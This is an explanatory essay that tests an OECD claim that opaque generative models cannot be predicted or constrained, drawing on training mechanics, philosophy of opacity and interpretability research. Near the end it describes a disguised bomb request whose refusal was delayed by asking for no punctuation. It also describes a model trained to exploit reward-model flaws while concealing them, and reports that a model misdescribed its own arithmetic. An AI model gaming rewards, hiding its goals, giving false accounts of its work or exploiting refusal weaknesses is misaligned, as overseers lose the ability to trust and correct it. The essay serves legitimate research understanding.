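# Why complex and opaque generative AI models are hard to constrain and to make reliable

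## How generative models are made, and the OECD's claim about them

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce new content, such as text, images or software code, in response to a request. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, work mainly with text. Developers make generative models by having a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers in a very large calculation until its results fit a huge collection of examples, rather than by writing instructions for each task. The resulting model can translate a contract or fix a program, but this process doesn't produce an explanation of how the model does so.

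In *AI language models* (2023), a report for policymakers, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, claims that even developers do not understand how language models reach their outputs, and that this makes the models unpredictable and impossible to constrain. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know roughly how people build and run these models.

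### Neural networks and their weights

Nearly all current language models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that consists of many small units of much the same kind. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, for instance one that turns any negative number into zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ therefore gives out

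f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's and b are adjustable. These adjustable numbers are the model's weights, or parameters: the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Units sit in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next.

Each unit does only simple arithmetic, and the difficulty comes from the number of weights. Among the models that the OECD surveyed in 2023, Google's ALBERT, which counted as small, had 31 million parameters, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Larger models are not always better, because the amount of training data and computing power also matters. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, reportedly outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, on a range of tasks.

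A model's architecture is the layout of its units. Most language models use some version of the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention calculates how much each token should draw on each of the other tokens available to it. In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention adds information about "trophy" to the numbers that stand for "it". A Transformer can process all the tokens of an input in parallel, while its predecessors had to process them in sequence. The time this saves is a large part of why developers could build models of this size.

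### How training sets the weights

At the start the weights are random and the model's output is gibberish. Pre-training, the longest stage, changes that with one simple exercise. The computer takes a passage from the training data, has the model assign a probability to every possible next token, and compares those probabilities with the token that really comes next. The measure of error, or loss, for a passage is

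L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each actual token, given all the tokens before it. If the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss. If it gave the actual token a probability of one in a hundred, that token adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily.

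The computer then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it. Developers run this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Nobody enters the rules of French grammar or the boiling point of water. If an arrangement of weights that captures French grammar helps to predict French text, gradient descent tends to move the weights towards it, without anyone needing to know what it looks like.

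After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may well produce more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. They collect conversations in which the assistant answers well and train the model to predict the next token in them, as it did in pre-training.

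Developers then train the model further using feedback. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train another network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It assigns each answer a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Developers then adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. Developers have since added other kinds of feedback, such as automatic checks on whether code runs or a calculation is correct, and judgements from other AI models.

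Developers have a great deal of control over how a model is made. They choose the data, the architecture and the training objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers. But they do not write the rules that the finished model follows. If an ordinary tax program charges somebody the wrong rate, a programmer can find the line of code that sets the rate and change it. When a language model gets the rate wrong, there is no such line to change, because the error comes from some of its billions of weights acting together. The usual remedy is more training.

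Developers sometimes write rules for a model in plain language. The OECD pointed to Sparrow, a dialogue system from DeepMind, as a model whose behaviour is subject to simple rules about harmful advice. But those rules were instructions for human raters, who judged whether Sparrow's answers broke them. DeepMind used the ratings in training, so the rules influenced the model's weights indirectly, alongside other feedback.

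### How a trained model produces text

Once training is over, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Given some text, the model's last layer yields a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the operator picks. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can come next: "Canberra" with a score of 2, "Sydney" with 1 and "a" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, "Canberra" rises to 87% and "Sydney" falls to 12%.

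The software then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and feeds the longer text back through the model to get the next set of scores, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for all later draws, so an early "Sydney" can completely change the rest of the answer. The draw itself does not check whether a token is true. Many current models produce a long stretch of working, which developers call reasoning, before answering, and they generate it with the same loop.

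The company that offers the model usually places a system prompt before the conversation, containing standing instructions such as "You are a customer service assistant for an airline; do not discuss competitors." The system prompt enters the model as tokens, just as the user's question does, rather than running as a program. It shifts the probabilities of what comes next, by an amount that depends on the weights.

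### The claim and its two wordings

The OECD's claim appears twice, in different wording, in the English text of *AI language models*. The executive summary describes many language models as based on opaque and complex neural networks. It adds that the lack of understanding, including among developers, of how they operate and reach particular outputs "leads to unpredictability and inability to constrain behaviour". The later passage falls under Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, of the OECD's AI Principles, a set of recommendations from 2019. The heading there makes a weaker claim, that lack of understanding "can lead to" the same two results, but the text two sentences below it uses "leads to" again.

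This small difference in wording changes the claim substantially. "Can lead to" is a warning that ignorance of a model's inner workings sometimes leaves people unable to predict or constrain it, and a single good example would confirm it. "Leads to" states a general connection, which can be read loosely or strictly. The loose reading is like saying that smoking leads to cancer, which people say without meaning that every smoker gets it. The strict reading is that nobody could ever constrain a model without understanding it first, which a single counterexample would disprove.

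It is hard to say which the OECD meant, but most of the evidence favours the flat version. The French summary has "conduit à" ("leads to"), and *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm*, an OECD post that announced the report, repeats the sentence almost unchanged. The post also goes further on the ignorance itself, stating that for all but the simplest models there is "no significant understanding" of how they generate their outputs. The OECD was milder elsewhere in the report. In its discussion of transparency, it wrote that developers "often" do not understand how a model combines variables to make predictions, and that the correlations inside a neural network are mostly hard for the human mind to follow "without additional tools", which suggests that tools could make them easier to follow.

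The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, prepared the report in consultation with delegates to its Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, most of them national officials in charge of AI policy. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, the body above the working party, approved it by written procedure on 10 March 2023, and the OECD released it that April. The staff interviewed people from DeepMind, Hugging Face and Meta, among others, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, contributed in writing. Many informed people therefore read the claim, but it is a judgement in a policy paper, not the result of an experiment, and the OECD cited no study for it in either place. The OECD used the claim to support a call for quality control methods and standards.

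The OECD returned to the subject in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024), which drew on advice from an expert group on AI futures. The group began with 38 potential risks, and the report settled on ten priorities. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a later OECD paper, reproduces the list. The ninth item is AI systems "lacking sufficient explainability and interpretability", which "erode accountability". Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal computation. Explainability is the ability to tell an affected person, in usable terms, why a system gave a particular output.

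In 2023 the OECD linked lack of understanding to unpredictable behaviour that nobody can constrain, but in the 2024 entry it linked it to a loss of accountability. In 2024 the OECD separately listed unexpected harm from systems whose objectives do not match what people want, and attributed that harm to inadequate alignment methods. However, in *AI's potential futures*, a post about the 2024 report, the OECD called opacity a cross-cutting risk that can make many other risks worse.

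### From answering questions to taking actions

In 2023 the OECD also left open whether powerful models should be free to act in the world themselves, for instance by sending emails, buying goods or posting on social media. At the time it described their use as passive question-answering. In its post on the release, the OECD noted that even a model that only answers questions can do harm, such as by giving somebody bad medical advice.

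Companies have since settled the question in practice by connecting language models to other software. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority, traces this change in ChatGPT, which was only a language model when OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023 and, in June 2025, support for a common protocol that connects models to outside applications. Systems of this kind can now send emails and book appointments.

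The model still only generates tokens, but some of them form a request in a fixed format, for example to send a certain message to a certain address. Ordinary software around the model recognises the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. This repeats until the task is complete or somebody stops it. As Darous describes it, the system receives a request, draws up a plan and executes it through its tools, and some steps may wait for the user's approval.

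A system that works like this is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, over several steps and with limited supervision. The term has no settled definition. In *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), the OECD compared existing definitions and identified their common features. According to the OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, AI agents perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as inputs and circumstances change. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for larger systems in which several agents coordinate, divide up a task and work on it for extended periods with minimal human supervision.

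The amount of remaining supervision varies a lot. *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (PPC Land) reports that the paper distinguishes four levels of autonomy in action. At the first level, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, the system proposes an action and goes ahead only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person steps in, and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of deployed agents, finds that they are increasingly able to do professional and personal tasks with limited human involvement.

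This makes the 2023 claim more important. A person can ignore a strange answer, but not an email that has already gone to the wrong customer, and an agent may take dozens of further steps based on one bad sampled output.

### The argument in five steps

The OECD put its reasoning into a single sentence, and it helps to pull the parts of that sentence asunder, because different evidence bears on each. Two liberties are involved. The OECD named unpredictability and the inability to constrain behaviour side by side, as joint results of the lack of understanding; the version below puts them in sequence, on the thought that people can hardly restrain behaviour they cannot foresee. The conclusion about reliability is also an addition. It is not in the sentence, but it is what the OECD was worried about, since its principle on safety asks that AI systems "function appropriately" in normal use, in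 foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Written out in full, and with the stronger "leads to", the argument runs:

1. Generative models are complex: they consist of billions of weights whose effects depend on one another.
2. So nobody, including the developers, understands how they reach their outputs.
3. So nobody can predict how they will behave.
4. So nobody can constrain their behaviour.
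5. So nobody can show that they are reliable.

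## What complexity and opacity mean

Complexity and opacity are different properties, although the OECD tends to describe neural networks as "opaque and complex" together. Complexity is the number of interacting parts in a model or system, and how much its behaviour depends on their interaction. A system is opaque when people cannot know, or cannot follow, how it arrives at its outputs. A secret formula with two terms is opaque without being complex, while engineers understand jet engines well despite their complexity. So the fact that these models have billions of interacting weights does not by itself show that nobody understands them. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on where the complexity comes from.

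### Weights and the interactions between them

The number of weights in a model causes the least trouble on its own, although people usually mention it first. If a formula multiplies each of a billion inputs by its own weight and adds up the results, anyone can find what the forty-millionth input contributes by looking at one multiplication, and the answer does not depend on any other input.

The trouble starts with the simple function that each unit applies to its total. Consider a unit that gives out

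max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is the sum of two inputs minus one, with any negative result turned into zero. If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes nothing, because the output is 0 both times. If x₂ is 1, the same change raises the output from 0 to 1. The question "how much does x₁ contribute?" has no answer until somebody says what x₂ is.

Mathematicians call a function like this non-linear. Without non-linear functions, several layers could do no more than one. If one layer multiplied its input by a table of weights A and the next multiplied the result by a table B, a single layer with the combined table BA would give the same output. For any given input, each unit of the kind above either is active or outputs zero, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Language models have far more than 300 units,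 and attention adds further interactions between the tokens. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives similar reasons why even experts often cannot follow these models: non-linear dependencies, large numbers of parameters and many layers.

### Concepts spread over many neurons

Researchers often call a unit in a network a neuron, and a pattern inside a model that stands for something recognisable a feature. The easiest way to understand a network would be to find out what each neuron responds to. This would be slow but not especially hard if each neuron matched one feature, so that one responded only to French text and another only to dogs. In large language models, features and neurons seem to match up badly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with a single clear meaning appear to be rare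 in these models, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Their explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, roughly speaking more features than neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mix of neuron values, and the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case of this with three features in two dimensions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must store whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it is a contract. It can give each feature a direction 120° from the others:

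- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- contract: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the layer adds their directions together. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two neuron values by that feature's direction, adds the two products and turns a negative total into zero. For a text whose only feature is French, the neurons hold (1, 0). The total for French is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The total for dog is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0, and the same happens for contract. Two neurons can therefore represent three features without loss when only one feature is present, but they work less well when features occur together.

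| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Readings for French, dog, contract |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, dog and contract | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, each is read back at half strength. A French contract about a dog gives the same neuron values as a text with none of the three features, and as Shi and colleagues point out, no method of reading could tell the two apart. The example also explains the muddled neurons. The first neuron goes up for French and down for both dogs and contracts, so someone who studied only that neuron would struggle to say what it was for.

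This arrangement is worth the errors only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. If each of the three appeared independently in one text in a hundred, two or more would coincide in about three texts in ten thousand, so the layer could represent a third feature with only occasional errors. Elhage and colleagues observed this effect in tiny networks trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

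Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many overlapping features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if features really are directions, the number that a layer can store and make accessible grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The number of features active at once is more of a limit. According to Shi and colleagues, if the next layer reads features by plain weighted sums, the width a layer needs grows roughly with the square of the number active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

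Whether large language models work this way is less certain. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their toy results carried over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it, because this can happen without any overlap. If two features have perpendicular directions that are rotated 45° from two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Some researchers argued in late 2026 that individual neurons are tidier than the hypothesis suggests. But either overlap or rotation would make the number of weights or neurons a poor guide to complexity, because the parts that make sense to a person would not be the parts listed in the model's file.

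### The system around the model

An AI product is rarely just a model. An airline's chat assistant, for example, might combine a model that one company trained and another fine-tuned on customer conversations, a search program that adds passages from the airline's policy documents to each request, and a booking tool that the model can call. If someone edits a policy document, the assistant may answer the same question differently, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

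The OECD also described this wider complexity, observing that it can be difficult and costly to work out which parties and what data went into a language model, which makes it hard to hold the right party accountable. It added that many products build on existing models that give their users little visibility.

Ordinary software can become complex in the same way. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Creel describes how climate models grow piece by piece. Scientists add a module for clouds or sea ice, something breaks, and a programmer patches it with a fix that has no basis in theory but makes the model run. Mistakes can go unnoticed for years even in widely used programs. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, compared the results of the same calculation in two standard software packages, they found coding errors that cosmologists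 had not known about. People wrote every line of those packages, so writing the rules by hand doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result, but it does mean there is a line to correct once someone finds the error.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Complexity and randomness are different properties, though they are easy to confuse because both can make a system surprising. A coin toss is random but simple, while multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes a lot of work and always gives the same answer.

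A language model's output is partly random by design. The software samples each token according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. An operator can switch this off by setting the temperature to 0, at which the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The same request should then get the same answer every time.

Even at temperature 0, where a model is set to always choose the most probable next token, the same request often produces different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of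 Feynman's birth. They differed at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines found that a chip that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time. The main problem is therefore not that chips do many sums at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, as a popular theory held.

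Each request was processed alongside a different set of other requests. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds up the numbers for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other users' requests can change the last digits of a token's score. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

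The researchers made the order of addition the same regardless of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42. The researchers didn't need to know what any of the model's weights meant to make this change. The system's answers are now repeatable, but it is still as complex and hard to follow as before.

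### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and states may keep the workings secret, the people concerned may lack the technical skill to understand them, or the opacity may come from the way machine learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate. Burrell traces this last form to a mismatch between calculations over a huge number of dimensions and the way people reason and give things meaning. The distinction is useful because a court order can end secrecy and a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither helps with the mismatch.

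Opacity also depends on the person trying to understand the process. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, which he thought were too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice.

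Under this definition, missing a single relevant element is enough to make a process opaque, so opacity depends largely on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication counts, a supermarket's payroll program is opaque to everybody. Humphreys accepted that what is relevant varies with the kind of process, and gave the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician needs to see and another regards as trivial. Similarly, a developer checking whether a language model will leak a password needs to know different things from a teacher who wants to know why it marked an essay down. It therefore makes little sense to call a model opaque without saying for what purpose.

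Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, according to what is known about a system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the system follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Having any one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, a customer of an AI service could know the model's code and weights completely but still lack run transparency because they have no record of how many other requests the server was handling at the time.

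Creel disagrees with Humphreys mainly about what a person would learn from following a calculation step by step. Humphreys had earlier suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each stage. Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle, because anyone can go through the records of a fast program after it has finished. Someone with a neural network's weights and an input picture could trace every neuron's response and arrive at the right classification, but would still not know why the network put the picture in that class or how much each neuron contributed.

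Creel notes that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the system has learned. This distinction helps to explain why developers can know a lot about some aspects of a model and little about others. They chose gradient descent and can describe it exactly, but they cannot describe the procedure it produced in the weights.

The word "opaque" is also ambiguous. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use it sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans trying to know about it. The OECD's phrase "neural networks that are opaque" makes opacity seem to be a property of the network, like its number of layers, but Humphreys defines it as a relation between a process and a person at a particular time. If he is right, better tools could make a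 network less opaque without changing its weights.

### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Creel uses "transparency" to mean knowledge of how a system works. In policy, the word more often means a company's disclosure of information about a system, such as its data, its tests and the fact that it is in use. The OECD's 2023 report uses the word this way, to include telling people when they are dealing with a language model, giving guidance on appropriate use and warning against misuse. The OECD also wanted meaningful information about how developers build models, and cited BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, and Meta's OPT-175B as good examples.

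Explainability concerns the people an outcome affects. The OECD asked for easy-to-understand information so that people adversely affected by an outcome can challenge it. According to the guest post on the OECD's site, an explanation has to suit its audience, because what is clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge.

In its discussion of transparency and explainability, the OECD remarks that developers often do not understand how a model combines variables. This remark concerns interpretability, which is separate from disclosure. A company can publish a model's training data, test scores and weights without being able to interpret the model, or it can interpret the model well and tell the public nothing.

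A system's output can be explained even when the system is not interpretable. Creel discusses LIME, a method that researchers have applied to medical diagnosis systems. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of a patient's case, records how the diagnosis changes and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show a doctor that a headache counted towards flu and a lack of fatigue counted against it. This may be all the doctor wants, but the formula describes the system's behaviour from outside and only for cases close to this one. It doesn't reveal how the system weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, so the explanation can satisfy a patient and still be wrong about how the system reached its diagnosis.

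### Three cases

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 500 + 10 × years in current job − 60 × missed payments, refuses anyone below 480 and keeps the formula secret. An applicant with two years in her job and one missed payment scores 460, and the lender refuses her without giving a reason. The system is opaque to her even though it is simple. The lender can predict every decision and can quickly change the rule. This is the kind of opacity Burrell calls secrecy, and publishing the formula would remove it, because the applicant could then see that she would have scored 520 without the missed payment.

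BLOOM is nearly the reverse, because BigScience published its weights, about 176 billion of them, along with a lot of information about how it made the model. Checking by hand how BLOOM picked a single token would take more than 5,500 years, at one multiplication per weight and one multiplication per second. The person checking would then have the token and a very long list of sums, but no reason for the choice that a person could use. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the habit of treating the ability to see a system as the ability to know how it works and to govern it. A model with public weights is a clear example of the difference.

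In the last case, a tax office picks returns for audit with a statistical model that combines twenty factors. Its analysts wrote the model, can say what each factor does, and have published the method in a technical paper. A shopkeeper whose return is picked reads the paper and understands none of it. The process is opaque to the shopkeeper but not to the analysts, as Humphreys's definition allows. The shopkeeper needs somebody to explain in ordinary words that the reported expenses were unusually high for a shop of that size. Publishing more or doing research on the model would not help.

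### The opacity that the argument needs

The argument drawn from the OECD's claim is that nobody, including the developers, understands how generative models reach their outputs, and that nobody can therefore predict or constrain them. The lender and the tax office can predict and constrain their systems, so the opacity that troubles their applicants and taxpayers doesn't support the argument. That opacity may be very unjust, and a right to an explanation can address it, but it doesn't make a system unpredictable to the people who run it. The argument depends on the kind of opacity that BLOOM has, which affects even experts with access to all its files. In Creel's terms, they lack functional transparency about the procedure that the model has learned.

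The argument is about what people understand now, so it does not need essential opacity, the kind that no human could ever overcome. The OECD seems to have expected progress, since it called further research "essential to understand these complex models" in the same report. Complexity alone does not establish even the weaker claim that people don't understand the models now. Engineers understand a jet engine without tracking every molecule of fuel, because they have found parts at the right level, such as the compressor and the turbine, and know what each one does. Evidence beyond the number of weights is needed to tell whether a language model has parts like that and whether anybody can find them.

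Disclosure cannot remove this opacity either. If the developers do not know what procedure their model has learned, a regulator cannot get that knowledge by ordering them to hand over their files. Releasing the weights still helps, because outsiders can then run their own tests and look for the model's working parts, but they would still have to work out the procedure themselves.

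## How much of a model's inner working can now be explained

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states in its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* that "nobody understands how large language models work". Its October 2023 post, *decomposing language models into understandable components*, explains more precisely that researchers know all of a trained network's arithmetic but do not know why it results in the behaviour people see.

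In March 2025, however, researchers at the same company published a step-by-step account of how one of their models adds 36 and 59. So whether the argument's second step is true depends on how much of a model such accounts cover and how trustworthy they are.

### Extracting features

To explain a computation, researchers first need to break it into parts that a person can understand. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers need a way to find the directions that correspond to features without knowing in advance what those directions represent.

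The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal values of the first. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. The researchers run the model on a lot of text and record the 1,000 values for each token. The autoencoder turns these into a longer list of, say, 20,000 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original 1,000 from that list. With so many numbers to work with, this would be easy, so the training penalises the autoencoder for using many of them at once. In a simple version, training lowers

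‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where x is the list of recorded values, x̂ is the rebuilt list, aᵢ is the activity of the i-th number in the longer list (never below zero), and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each token with a handful of active numbers, and each of the 20,000 is a candidate feature. A person or another AI model then reads the passages on which a candidate is most active and gives it a label, such as "French text".

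In the earlier example of French, dogs and contracts, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three directions and turn the neuron values (1, 0) into "French 1, dog 0, contract 0". But an autoencoder never rebuilds the neuron values perfectly, and the explanation leaves out whatever is lost.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds at one point in the calculation, but not how the model computed it. To study the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which has a similar design but learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so its features can stand in for the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of the neurons in that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model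 that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active on any one token.

### Linking features in a graph

Ameisen and colleagues then linked the features in what they call an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one particular prompt to one particular next token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to a range of tasks. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The procedure goes roughly like this:

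1. The researchers run the prompt through the model and record how much each token draws on the others through attention. They keep these attention patterns fixed from then on.
2. They replace the neurons with transcoder features. Where the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, they add a correction, called an error node, so that the totals match the real model on this prompt.
3. For every pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one adds to the later one. This is a × w, the activity of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection between them.
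4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes in the graph to a tenth, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group features with similar roles by hand. In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" group leads to a "Texas" group, which combines with a "say a capital" group to produce "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, researchers change the features inside the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas. The graph also contains a direct connection from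 "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths instead of adding the last digits and carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, using what is in effect a memorised addition table. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give the model's answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

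Ameisen and colleagues separately tested the two paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently output 98. The size estimate was intact, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. However, suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, not a number ending in 2 as 6 + 6 would suggest, and the researchers warned against reading too much into the exact digits. The test supports the claim that the model computes the size and the last digit on separate paths, but it does not confirm every detail of how the two are combined.

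Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They computed the graph for this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model's account does not match what it did. A fairly simple explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from texts that describe the school method, while gradient descent separately produced weights that get sums right, and nothing in training required the description to match the computation.

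The model also uses the memorised table in text that contains no explicit sums. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in a list of academic references just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a publication year ending in 5. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Nobody has explained what leads the model to add in this context, and Lindsey and colleagues leave the question to future work.

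### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes that the researchers chose to present. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, most of which were short. They were judging a tool they had built themselves, with no fixed standard for what counts as insight. Even in the successful cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

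The replacement is also a fairly rough copy. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues ran the transcoder without corrections and compared its most likely next token with the real model's. The two matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts, limited to ones where the real model was right but less than 80% confident. In the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error in rebuilding the neurons' output was about 22% on a normalised scale. With the corrections, the totals match exactly, but only because the error nodes contain everything left unexplained. When the researchers disturbed the corrected copy and the real model in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar in later layers.

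Another gap is that the method keeps attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another without explaining why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) partly fills this gap by extending the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features too.

One case study shows that an explanation can be useful but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues disguised a request for bomb-making instructions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer but refused from its second sentence on. The graph linked the late refusal to features for the start of a new sentence. The researchers guessed that asking for an answer without punctuation would delay the refusal, and when they tried it, it did somewhat. The explanation had helped them find a weakness they hadn't known about. But they could not use the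 graph to learn why the refusal had not started sooner, because the graph contains only active features and the features for refusing had mostly stayed inactive.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Interpretability tools face a harder test when researchers do not already know what to look for. Marks and colleagues set up such a test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests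 that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary customer would, did not.

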